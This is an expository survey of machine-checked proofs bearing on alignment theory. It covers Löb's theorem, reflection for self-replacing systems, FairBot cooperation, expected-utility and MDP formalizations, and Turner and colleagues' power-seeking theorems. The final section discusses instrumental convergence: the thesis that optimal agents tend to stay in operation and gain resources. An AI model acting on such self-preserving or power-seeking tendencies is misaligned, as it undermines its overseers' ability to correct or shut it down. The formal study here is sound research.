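Saitou and Noguchi proved both incompleteness theorems for arithmetic in Lean 4. The two theorems apply to different theories. The proofs were first complete, with no `sorry` placeholders, on September 4, 2024, and contained no AI-generated code at that point.

The first theorem, as proved in Lean, covers extensions of R₀, an extremely weak theory. R₀ contains individual facts such as 2 + 3 = 5, 2 · 3 = 6 and 2 ≠ 3, and, for each number n, an axiom that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1, …, n − 1. It has no general laws, not even x + y = y + x. An extension T of R₀ is incomplete if a program can recognize T's axioms and T never proves that a search through the numbers succeeds when it fails.

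The second theorem covers consistent extensions of IΣ₁, again with recognizable axioms. IΣ₁ has the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order, and allows proof by induction only for statements of the form "this search succeeds". PA extends IΣ₁ by allowing induction for every statement. The Lean version of Löb's theorem also applies to extensions of IΣ₁, without assuming they are consistent.

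A direct proof of the third condition would have required writing out long formal derivations inside IΣ₁, which Saitou and Noguchi describe as working with a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system. They avoided this by using Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of the theory, meaning every structure in which its axioms hold. They took an arbitrary model V of IΣ₁ and reasoned about its elements as ordinary Lean objects. Because V was arbitrary, anything they proved true in it was provable in IΣ₁.

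They still had to encode formulas and proofs as numbers. Their encoding treats each number as a finite set whose members are the positions of the 1s in its binary form, counting from 0 on the right. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it encodes the set {0, 2}. They could also use induction only for the statements that IΣ₁ allows, but Lean's automation checks most of this. They still had to write a few formulas explicitly, including the one for the consistency of T, because these formulas appear in the theorems themselves.

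Whether T can prove its own consistency depends on how the consistency formula defines provability. Under J. Barkley Rosser's definition, a proof of φ counts only if no earlier proof refutes φ. For a consistent theory, this gives exactly the same theorems as the usual definition. Yet T can prove that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense, a result Saitou and Noguchi also checked in Lean.

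Rosser's definition doesn't help the agent, which needs □φ → φ for every φ. Let □ be any definition of provability that satisfies condition 1, and let ψ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to ¬□ψ. If T proves □ψ → ψ, then it proves □ψ → ¬□ψ, and therefore ¬□ψ. Since T proves ¬□ψ equivalent to ψ, it also proves ψ and, by condition 1, □ψ, so T is inconsistent.

On April 6, 2025, the same project finished a proof of Solovay's completeness theorem. The theorem is about GL, or provability logic, a small formal language with letters for sentences, the usual logical connectives and □. Its rules for □ are the three derivability conditions and Löb's theorem in the form □(□A → A) → □A. Robert Solovay proved that GL captures everything PA can prove about provability in general. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing its letters with sentences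 of arithmetic and reading □ as "provable in PA".

Alignment researchers often reason in GL because it is much simpler than arithmetic, and Solovay's theorem justifies the practice. Working in GL also makes the questions decidable, since any formula that GL can't prove fails in some finite model, which a program can find. Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem. The Reservoir page for their library, *Foundation*, also lists a classification of all provability logics.

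### Reflection in HOL4

A reflection principle has the form "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove all such principles about itself, but a stronger theory can prove them about a weaker one. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this in the proof assistant HOL4 in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015).

HOL4's logic is higher-order logic (HOL), and the work involves two copies of it. Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4's users work in. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic within outer HOL, where formulas and proofs are data. Kumar and others had already proved in HOL4 that inner HOL is sound, meaning that every theorem of inner HOL is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar added a model in which the symbols of inner HOL mean the same as those of outer HOL. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore holds in outer HOL.

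Outer HOL can't prove that such a model exists, because it would then have proved its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed that some type μ is "strongly inaccessible". This means that μ is uncountable and too large to build from smaller collections, either by taking all subsets of one or by uniting fewer than μ of them. For a given φ, HOL4 can then prove the following:

> If μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than HOL's basic infinite type, and inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

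HOL4 can't state this as a single theorem about all φ, because no consistent logic of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. Instead, a program of about 1,800 lines takes a formula and constructs the theorem for it, and HOL4 checks the result. The formula must not mention μ, but it can be false, in which case the theorem implies that inner HOL doesn't prove the formula. MIRI's *New paper* reports that implementing this raised difficulties that weren't obvious from the earlier theory. The most important came from polymorphism, which lets a single HOL definition apply to many types.

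### A system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install any new version of itself. One safe policy is to keep the update mechanism fixed and require a proof that the rest of the new version is safe. The designers then need to justify the proof checker and the reflection principle only once.

A more flexible system would also allow changes to the update mechanism. Each new version might then approve its successors by new rules, so the reflection principle has to work repeatedly. The principle above can't be used repeatedly, because outer HOL assumes an inaccessible type and proofs in inner HOL can't make the same assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar solved this with "model polymorphism", a technique from MIRI's report on Vingean reflection.

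They write Safe t v for the claim that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. They also define a hierarchy of large-cardinal assumptions, LCA:

- LCA 0 μ says that HOL's basic infinite type fits inside μ.
- LCA (t + 1) μ says that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset Q that satisfies LCA t Q.

LCA 3 μ, for instance, says that μ is the largest of three nested inaccessible collections. The system installs a version v only if inner HOL proves this:

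> For every t, if LCA t μ, then Safe t v.

For any such v, the reflection principle gives a slightly weaker conclusion in outer HOL:

> For every t, if LCA (t + 1) μ, then Safe t v.

The conclusion is weaker because guaranteeing the same number of updates takes one more inaccessible. The designers can prove in two steps that the first version, v₀, meets the original requirement: for every t, if LCA t μ, then Safe t v₀.

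1. For t = 0, they verify v₀ directly, ignoring updates.
2. For t + 1, they assume LCA (t + 1) μ. They need v₀ to be safe for t + 1 updates. After the first update, some version v is running and t updates remain, so it is enough to prove Safe t v for every v that v₀ would install. By the update rule, inner HOL has proved the requirement for v. Since LCA (t + 1) μ holds, the reflection principle gives Safe t v.

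Reflection uses up one inaccessible and installing v uses up one update, so both counts fall by one. Suppose that LCA 3 μ holds and v₀ has to be safe for three updates. Reflection shows that the next version is safe for two updates. LCA 2 holds inside the model that reflection uses, and this is the assumption the next version needs to approve a successor that is safe for one update.

In the sequence from T₁₀ down to T, each successor had to use a weaker theory than its parent. Here t is a variable, so every version must meet the same requirement, and a later version can use the same argument about its own successors.

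The final guarantee still assumes LCA t μ for every t, which HOL can't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the assumption holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, a very large infinity that set theorists often study. A smaller cardinal would be enough, namely an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessibles below it. Standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove that even one inaccessible exists. Still, most set theorists would probably accept the assumption, and the guarantee seems more likely to fail because of a mistake in the definition of Safe than because of a mistake about infinite sets.

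Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principles but left a working self-modifying system for future work. MIRI planned next to build toy agents inside HOL that would reason with model polymorphism.

An existing program, the proof checker Milawa, replaces itself without assuming any large cardinals. It accepts a new version of its checker given a proof that whenever the new version proves a statement φ, the old version could have proved φ too. Löb's theorem allows such a proof. This is enough for a program whose job is to accept theorems, but an agent that has to keep a reactor cool needs φ to be true.

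### FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma

GL also applies to cooperation between AI systems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to cooperate by staying silent or to defect by betraying the other. If both cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by defecting, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both cooperate than if both defect.

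*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of the game in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The search has no time limit, so these are idealized programs.

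When two FairBots meet, it may seem that each will wait for the other. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. The definition of FairBot gives □B → A and □A → B. The rest follows in GL:

1. □A → □□A, by condition 3.
2. □□A → □B, by applying conditions 1 and 2 to □A → B.
3. □B → A, by the definition of the first FairBot.
4. □A → A, from lines 1 to 3.
5. A, by Löb's theorem.

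The same argument with A and B swapped proves B, so both FairBots cooperate. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which also prevents the agent from trusting its successor. The FairBots don't need the same source code, because the proof needs only the two implications about them.

This result is machine-checked. In *Löb's Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016) proved several versions of Löb's theorem in the proof assistant Agda for small formal languages of their own design. In the simplest version, the theorem is a built-in rule of the language, and twelve lines of code show that adding the rule is consistent if Agda is. A version of about a hundred lines derives the theorem from a quine, a program that outputs its own source code. Their proof about FairBots follows the five lines above, in a language that has Löb's theorem as a built-in rule but no general definition of a bot.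 Another of their languages has such a definition, but there they leave the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise.

Barasz and colleagues proved more general results about "modal agents", whose decisions are formulas of GL. One example is PrudentBot, which defects against opponents that cooperate with everyone. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and if PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

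A simple calculation in stages gives the result of any match between modal agents. At stage 0, every formula □X counts as true. At each later stage, □X counts as true if X was true at all earlier stages. The moves eventually stop changing, and the final ones are the moves the programs make.

| Player and opponent | Player's condition for cooperating | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
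| FairBot against FairBot | □B | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot, which always cooperates | □□⊥ | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

The early stages also show which assumptions each result needs. GL proves without further assumptions that two FairBots cooperate. To prove in GL that FairBot defects against DefectBot, we must assume that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. This is why PrudentBot has to assume consistency in its second test. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires a stronger assumption, that PA doesn't prove itself inconsistent.

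The stages form a chain, which is one of the finite models that describe GL. Saitou and Noguchi have checked in Lean that GL proves a formula exactly when it is true at every point of every such model. They also note that GL's fixed-point theorem follows easily from their formal version of the logic. The general results on modal agents need this theorem, because each agent's decision is defined in terms of the other's. Most of the remaining work in Lean would be defining modal agents and their matches.

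### Proof searches with a limit

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose T proves that, for all large enough k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough compared with log k, then T proves p(k) for all large enough k. The logarithm appears because writing k takes about log k digits. One consequence is that two FairBots that search for proofs of at most k characters cooperate if k is large enough.

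Lean already has much of what is needed to state Critch's theorem. Saitou and Noguchi defined a version of provability that counts only proofs whose code number is below a given bound, where a proof of n characters has a code number of roughly 2ⁿ. They used it to construct true sentences that T can prove only with proofs too long to write down. Proving Critch's theorem would take more work, because each use of a derivability condition makes a proof longer, and someone would have to bound the extra length at every step of the argument.

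### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem for extensions of IΣ₁ | Checked | The Lean proof includes the derivability conditions |
| GL captures what PA proves about provability | Checked | Lean accepted the proof in April 2025 |
| Reflection with the LCA hierarchy | Checked | HOL4 checks a theorem for each definition of Safe, with the large cardinals as a hypothesis |
| Two FairBots cooperate | Checked | The Agda proof has the rules of GL built in |
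| General theorems on modal agents | Statable now | GL and its finite models are in Lean |
| Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem | Statable now | Lean has provability with a size limit, but a proof also needs bounds on the length of each step |
| An agent that acts only on proofs can't approve a successor with the same theory by reasoning from its design | Statable now | The logic is Löb's theorem, but someone must define the agents and what counts as reasoning from a design |
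| A particular self-replacing system is safe | Statable now | The system and Safe need definitions, and the proof would assume LCA |
| Advanced AI systems will face the Löbian obstacle | Informal | No agreed model relates trained neural networks to agents that act only on proofs |

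## Decision theory and sequential choice in proof assistants

The agents in the previous section act only when they can prove that an action achieves their goal. Decision theory mostly studies agents that act on probabilities instead. In its standard model, an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Much of alignment theory assumes this model, and proof assistants have checked a good part of the mathematics behind it.

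### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known justification for the model comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. If p and r are lotteries, the mixture αp + (1 − α)r means playing p with probability α and r otherwise. Write p ≽ q if the agent finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q if it strictly prefers p, and p ∼ q if it is indifferent. The theorem uses four axioms, which apply to all lotteries p, q and r:

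1. Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Continuity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
4. Independence: for every α with 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

A preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all p and q,

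p ≽ q ⟺ Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x)

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves both directions in almost 2,400 lines of Isabelle. The proof of the harder direction constructs u from the agent's preferences. Suppose the best outcome is a trip to Paris and the worst is a trip to a remote village. By continuity, the agent considers some gamble between these two as good as a trip to Rome. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of Paris, Rome has utility 0.7. By independence, the agent can replace Rome with that gamble in any other lottery, so an even chance of Rome or the village is as good as a 35% chance of Paris and a 65% chance of the village. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of Paris, and that chance is its expected utility.

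### A Lean version with a faulty axiom

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) reports a Lean 4 proof that u exists and that any two such functions differ only in scale and zero point. But the continuity axiom in the printed Lean code is too strong. It applies whenever p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, and it requires one mixture of p and r that is strictly better than q and another that is strictly worse. Textbooks that use this form of the axiom apply it only when p ≻ q and q ≻ r, whereas Li's version also covers the case q = p.

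Suppose an agent prefers an apple to an orange, and let both p and q be the apple. The axiom then requires some gamble between the apple and the orange to be strictly better than the apple. But independence implies that the apple is better than any such gamble, so no agent with a strict preference can satisfy Li's axioms. The theorem is true, but it covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant u represents their preferences.

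The kernel can't detect this, because the proof is valid. Li also proved in Lean that ordinary expected-utility preferences satisfy independence, and trying to prove the same for continuity would have exposed the mistake. One of the two directions of the Isabelle theorem is that every expected-utility maximizer satisfies the axioms, so its proof includes this check.

The paper also presents applications to AI alignment, which it describes as machine-checked guarantees. The main one is a definition, `AlignedAIPreferences`, that lists conditions an aligned system should meet. Defining the conditions proves nothing about any AI system, and these conditions don't express what their names suggest. They include the faulty continuity axiom, so the only AI that meets them is indifferent between all outcomes, catastrophic ones included. Two other conditions would fail even after a repair:

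- `safetyConstraint` requires that, for every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so an AI that likes catastrophes best would pass.
- `deferencePrinciple` applies when everything that p matches or beats in the human's opinion, q matches or beats too. The human then finds q at least as good as p, but the condition makes the AI rank p at least as high as q. This is backwards.

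Another part of the code concerns reward models, which learn a utility function from human comparisons. Li states the central claim, that a model fitting consistent data has complete and transitive preferences, as an `axiom`, without proof. The claim is false because the definition allows a model's preferences to be unrelated to its utility function. If the data contain only "apple over orange", a model with that one preference and no others fits the data, but its preferences are incomplete. The axiom therefore allows a user to prove a contradiction in Lean, and from that any statement at all. The function that should construct utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, although a comment in the code gives the results as 0.85 for Apple shares and 0.72 for Microsoft.

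### Markov decision processes

A lottery models a single choice. When each action affects later options, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy from a state is the expected total of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1, which keeps the total finite. The optimal value v\*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s.

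The Bellman operator T finds v\* by improving a guess v:

(Tv)(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

For example, suppose a robot in room A can wait for a reward of 1 or move to room B for no reward. In room B it stays forever and gets 3 at every step. With γ = 1/2, room B is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which is 6. Moving from A is worth half of that, or 3, while waiting forever is worth only 2. Starting from a guess of zero, the operator gives:

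| Round | Value of A | Value of B | Better action in A | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Wait | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Tie | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 | Move | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.625 | 5.625 | Move | 0.375 |

The largest error halves each time because T is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, applying T to both gives results that differ by at most γd. Averaging over next states and taking a maximum can't increase the difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one function, v\*, satisfies Tv = v, and applying T repeatedly approaches it from any starting guess.

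Proof assistants have had this theory for several years. Zhang, whose Lean work on Q-learning supplied the examples for the four grades, reports that other researchers have proved the correctness of standard methods for solving MDPs. Zhang credits the proofs in Rocq to Vajjha and colleagues, and those in Isabelle to Chevallier and Fleuriot and, later, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz. The methods include value iteration, the procedure in the table. The power-seeking theorems also concern optimal policies in MDPs, so they can use the same definitions.

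### Learning from experience

Value iteration needs to know every transition probability, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm has to learn from the states and rewards it happens to encounter. Alongside Q-learning, Zhang proved the convergence of linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state. Both proofs use a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Let zₙ ≥ 0 be a random measure of the squared error after n updates, and suppose that

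E[zₙ₊₁ | the past] ≤ (1 − Tₙ)zₙ + C·Tₙ²

for some constant C and positive step sizes Tₙ. If the Tₙ add up to infinity and their squares have a finite sum, then zₙ converges to 0 with probability one. On average, each update removes a fraction Tₙ of the error and adds noise of size at most C·Tₙ². Step sizes of 1/(n + 2) meet both conditions, so the total noise is finite, but the shrinking never runs out.

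The theorem doesn't apply directly because each state depends on the previous one, so the noise in successive updates is related. Zhang groups the updates into longer and longer blocks. The noise in each block splits into a part that averages to zero given the past and a remainder small enough for the C·Tₙ² term to cover.

A textbook would omit much of the work that Lean required. Zhang had to construct a probability space of infinite sequences of states, using a theorem already in Mathlib. The formula for the expected update some steps ahead, given the current state, took about 1,000 lines, or a tenth of the project.

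The theorems assume finitely many states and a fixed policy that keeps visiting all of them, but most agents of interest change their behaviour as they learn. Zhang expects that covering policy gradient methods, which companies often use to train language models, would require major changes to the framework.

### Turning economics papers into Lean

Several results about groups of agents come from economics. In mid-2026, two teams released Lean libraries for this field, both named EconCSLib. The libraries differ mainly in how much a person checks.

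*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a workflow for researchers who don't know Lean. OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, reads a paper, extracts its definitions and theorems, and writes the statements and proofs in Lean. It collects the statements in one short file so that a person can check them without reading the proofs. One language model then translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. The agent moves lemmas that look useful for other papers to a shared library, which now covers auctions, matching, voting and some probability, including Markov decision processes.

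By July 2026, the agent had fully formalized 20 papers and partly formalized 4, in 986,391 lines of Lean, none of which Garg wrote. The unfinished papers need results that the libraries lack, two of them in computational complexity. The computation for the first 13 papers and about 5 in progress would have cost about $16,400 at list prices. The agent found no fatal errors in the published papers, but found unstated assumptions, some incorrect proofs of true theorems, and a bound that was apparently missing a factor of 2.

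People had reviewed only 10 of the 704 translated statements that need checking in the 20 finished papers, and all 10 came from one paper. The automated checks help, but Codex runs them too, and Garg notes that it may repeat its own mistakes. Reviewers also need to check the definitions behind the final statements, because a theorem about convex functions depends on how the shared library defines "convex". Garg admits to being unable to tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a common learning method, is right.

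Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep experts in charge of the definitions in *EconCSLib* and use AI mostly for proofs. Their library is much smaller, at over 40,000 lines, and includes a proof of Arrow's theorem. The theorem is about rules that combine any set of rankings of three or more options, made by finitely many voters, into a group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options using only the voters' rankings of that pair, then the group ranking always follows one particular voter's strict preferences. Tobias Nipkow had already proved the theorem in Isabelle, and Freek Wiedijk in Mizar.

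The library also defines Nash equilibrium, which hopes for AI safety via debate depend on. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize. Bei and colleagues don't list Nash's theorem among their finished results, but they do list Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the main ingredient of a standard proof. They also plan to record open problems as exact statements with `sorry` in place of the proof, so that AI systems can try to solve them.

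### What coherence theorems assume

Arguments about advanced AI often rely on the slogan "coherent agents maximize expected utility", which stands for several theorems with different premises. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an exact version for an agent that already knows the probabilities. An older theorem, by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, takes the value of money as given and shows that an agent's bets are coherent exactly when its betting odds obey the rules of probability (*On rereading Savage*, 2021).

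Leonard Savage derived both probability and utility from an agent's preferences between acts, which are functions from possible states of the world to consequences. *On rereading Savage* states that the preferences satisfy seven postulates if and only if they agree with expected utility for a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function. The measure is non-atomic, meaning that any event with positive probability splits into less likely ones. It is also only finitely additive, so the probabilities of infinitely many separate events need not add up to the probability of their union. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* adds that Savage's proof requires a very rich collection of events, closed under countable unions and intersections, and that Savage was unhappy with this but saw no way to avoid it.

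Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of Savage's theorem. The closest work is Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, which concerns options with several attributes and asks when an agent's utility is a sum of separate utilities for each attribute. Their main Lean theorem takes the hardest step as a hypothesis. They also claim to have proved that this hypothesis, a cancellation condition, doesn't follow from the other axioms. In its usual form for two attributes, the condition is:

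> If (x, q) ∼ (f, y) and (f, p) ∼ (a, q), then (x, p) ∼ (a, y).

But the counterexample is itself a preference with additive utility, and every such preference satisfies the condition, because adding the first two equations and cancelling the common terms gives the third. The cited Lean theorem instead shows that a sequence of equal steps in utility leaves gaps, as the whole numbers do.

In Savage's framework, an expected-utility maximizer can be indifferent between two acts even if one is better in every state. Yet the usual argument for coherence is that an incoherent agent will accept options that are worse whatever happens. For example, finite additivity allows the possible states to be divided into infinitely many events N₁, N₂, N₃, …, each with probability zero. If one act yields utility 1/n when Nₙ occurs and another always yields 0, the first is better in every state. But for any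 positive number ε, its utility exceeds ε only on finitely many of these events, which together have probability zero, so its expected utility is also 0. The forum post *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* argues that every preference satisfying Savage's axioms on the full set of acts has problems of this kind.

The theorems also don't establish that a real agent satisfies their axioms. The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade and end up where it started, with less money. This assumes that someone offers the trades and that the agent doesn't foresee the whole sequence. The argument is weaker for completeness, because an agent that can't compare A with B can decline to trade.

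A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome. Suppose outcomes are complete histories of everything the agent observes and does. An agent that follows any fixed rule of behaviour then maximizes expected utility for a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it follows the rule throughout and 0 to all others. This is easy to prove, and it holds even if the rule is to twitch at random-looking intervals. So saying that an agent maximizes expected utility doesn't predict its behaviour until someone restricts the outcomes or the utility functions. Arguments that AI systems will pursue large-scale goals need such a restriction, and the coherence theorems don't provide one.

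### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017 as an alternative to the standard account of how choices lead to outcomes. Its usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The agent can take only the closed box or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed.

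Functional decision theory treats the agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which the predictor has also computed. It recommends the output that would lead to the best results if the function returned it. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

A proof assistant could check this arithmetic, but the theory has no general definition of "if the function had that output". A deterministic function has only one output for a given input, so supposing a different one leads to a contradiction. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false assumption is always true. If the function in fact outputs "one box", then "if it outputs two boxes, the agent gets nothing" and "if it outputs two boxes, the agent gets a billion dollars" are both true, so the agent can't use implication to rank its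 options.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a diagram for each problem that shows which events depend on the function's output, and they acknowledge that there is still no general account of what would change if the output were different. Given a diagram, the recommendation can be calculated exactly. But the diagram contains the disputed judgement about what depends on the decision, and there is no agreed rule for deriving the diagram from a description of the agent and its surroundings. The FairBots avoid this problem because their rules refer only to what is provable. The broader claim that functional decision theory outperforms its rivals has no formal statement yet.

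### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for finitely many outcomes | Checked | The Isabelle proof covers both directions |
| Value iteration finds the optimal value in a finite MDP | Checked | Isabelle and Rocq both have proofs |
| Linear temporal-difference learning converges for a fixed policy | Checked | The Lean proof covers finite state spaces and certain step sizes |
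| Arrow's theorem | Checked | Isabelle, Mizar and Lean all have proofs |
| Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium | Statable now | Lean has the definition and Brouwer's theorem |
| Savage's theorem | Statable now | The statement needs only sets, functions and finitely additive probability |
| Reward models that fit consistent data have complete, transitive preferences | Statable now | Li's Lean statement is exact but false |
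| Coherent agents maximize expected utility | Informal | The slogan fixes neither the axioms nor the outcomes |
| Functional decision theory outperforms its rivals | Informal | The suppositions it relies on have no general definition |

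## Power-seeking theorems

We can predict little about how an expected utility maximizer will behave unless we know something about its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) developed, holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If the thesis is right, we can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

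The best-known power-seeking theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They concern agents that behave optimally in a Markov decision process (MDP), and how many reward functions make a given action optimal. The theorems are exact, but "power" and "most" have special meanings in them.

### Options and POWER

Suppose a robot starts at a fork. The left corridor ends in shutdown, and the right corridor leads to a choice between a workshop and a library. The robot can't turn back, and once it reaches shutdown, the workshop or the library, it stays there forever. The reward at each step depends only on the robot's current state.

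Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution function from the starting state s:

f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state at step t)

Here P(state at step t) is a list of probabilities, one for each state, so f gives the discounted number of visits to each state. If the robot turns left, f is 1 for the fork, γ for the left corridor, γ²/(1 − γ) for shutdown and 0 for every other state. Multiplying each entry of f by that state's reward and summing gives the policy's value. The set F(s) contains the functions f for all policies and represents the agent's options from s. It depends on the environment but not on the rewards.

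Some options are never strictly better than all the others. A function in F(s) is non-dominated if, for some rewards and some γ between 0 and 1, its value is strictly higher than that of every other function in F(s). If the robot could stay in either of two rooms or walk back and forth between them forever, walking back and forth would be dominated, because staying in the better room is always at least as good.

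The power of a state is the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. For a bounded distribution D over reward functions R,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V\* is the optimal value for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high.

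Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The left corridor leads only to shutdown, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. From the right corridor, the robot can choose the better of two places, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Turner and colleagues compute the same values: 1/2 for a terminal state and 2/3 for a state that offers two places to stay.

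These values depend on D. If D always rewards shutdown and nothing else, the left corridor has a POWER of 1 and the right corridor has 0.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues get a result that doesn't depend on one choice of the distribution D by counting over permutations, which reassign rewards among states. The orbit of D is the set of all distributions that result from permuting it. For two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on D, f₁ ≥most f₂ means that in every orbit, at least as many distributions satisfy f₁ > f₂ as satisfy f₁ < f₂.

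The definition also covers a single reward function, since D can put all its weight on one. Suppose the three final places have rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order, all other states have reward 0, and the robot maximizes its average reward in the long run:

| Shutdown | Workshop | Library | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
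| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six cases. The official definition also moves rewards to and from the fork and the corridors, which gives 120 different arrangements. Going right is strictly better in 76 of them and going left in 38. In the other 6, all three final places have reward 0 and going left and going right are equally good.

The two-to-one majority is specific to this example. In general, ≥most also holds when the split is even or when every comparison is a tie.

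### The main results

A set X contains a copy of a set Y if some permutation turns Y into a subset of X by swapping states in pairs and leaving any others alone. The three main results are:

- Proposition 6.6: if F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated part of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.
- Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in state s. It assumes that the options that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. If a′ can't lead back to s, then a ≥most a′ in the expected POWER of the next state. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions (or one with identical effects) in s, then a ≥most a′ in the probability of being optimal. Both conclusions hold for every γ from 0 to 1.
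- Theorem 6.13 concerns agents that maximize average reward. Let C and C′ be sets of long-run behaviours available from s, where each behaviour is a list of the share of time spent in each state. If C contains a copy of C′, and no other non-dominated behaviour shares a state with any member of C or C′, then C ≥most C′ in the probability of containing an optimal behaviour.

In each case, if the larger set also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse relation is false.

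The main idea of the proofs is to match each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right. If a reward function makes left strictly better for the robot, we can swap the rewards of the two corridors, and swap the reward of shutdown with that of the workshop. The route to the workshop is then worth what the route to shutdown was worth before, and vice versa. Since the route to shutdown was originally worth more, right is strictly better under the new function. Different functions have different swapped versions, so at least as many functions favour right as favour left.

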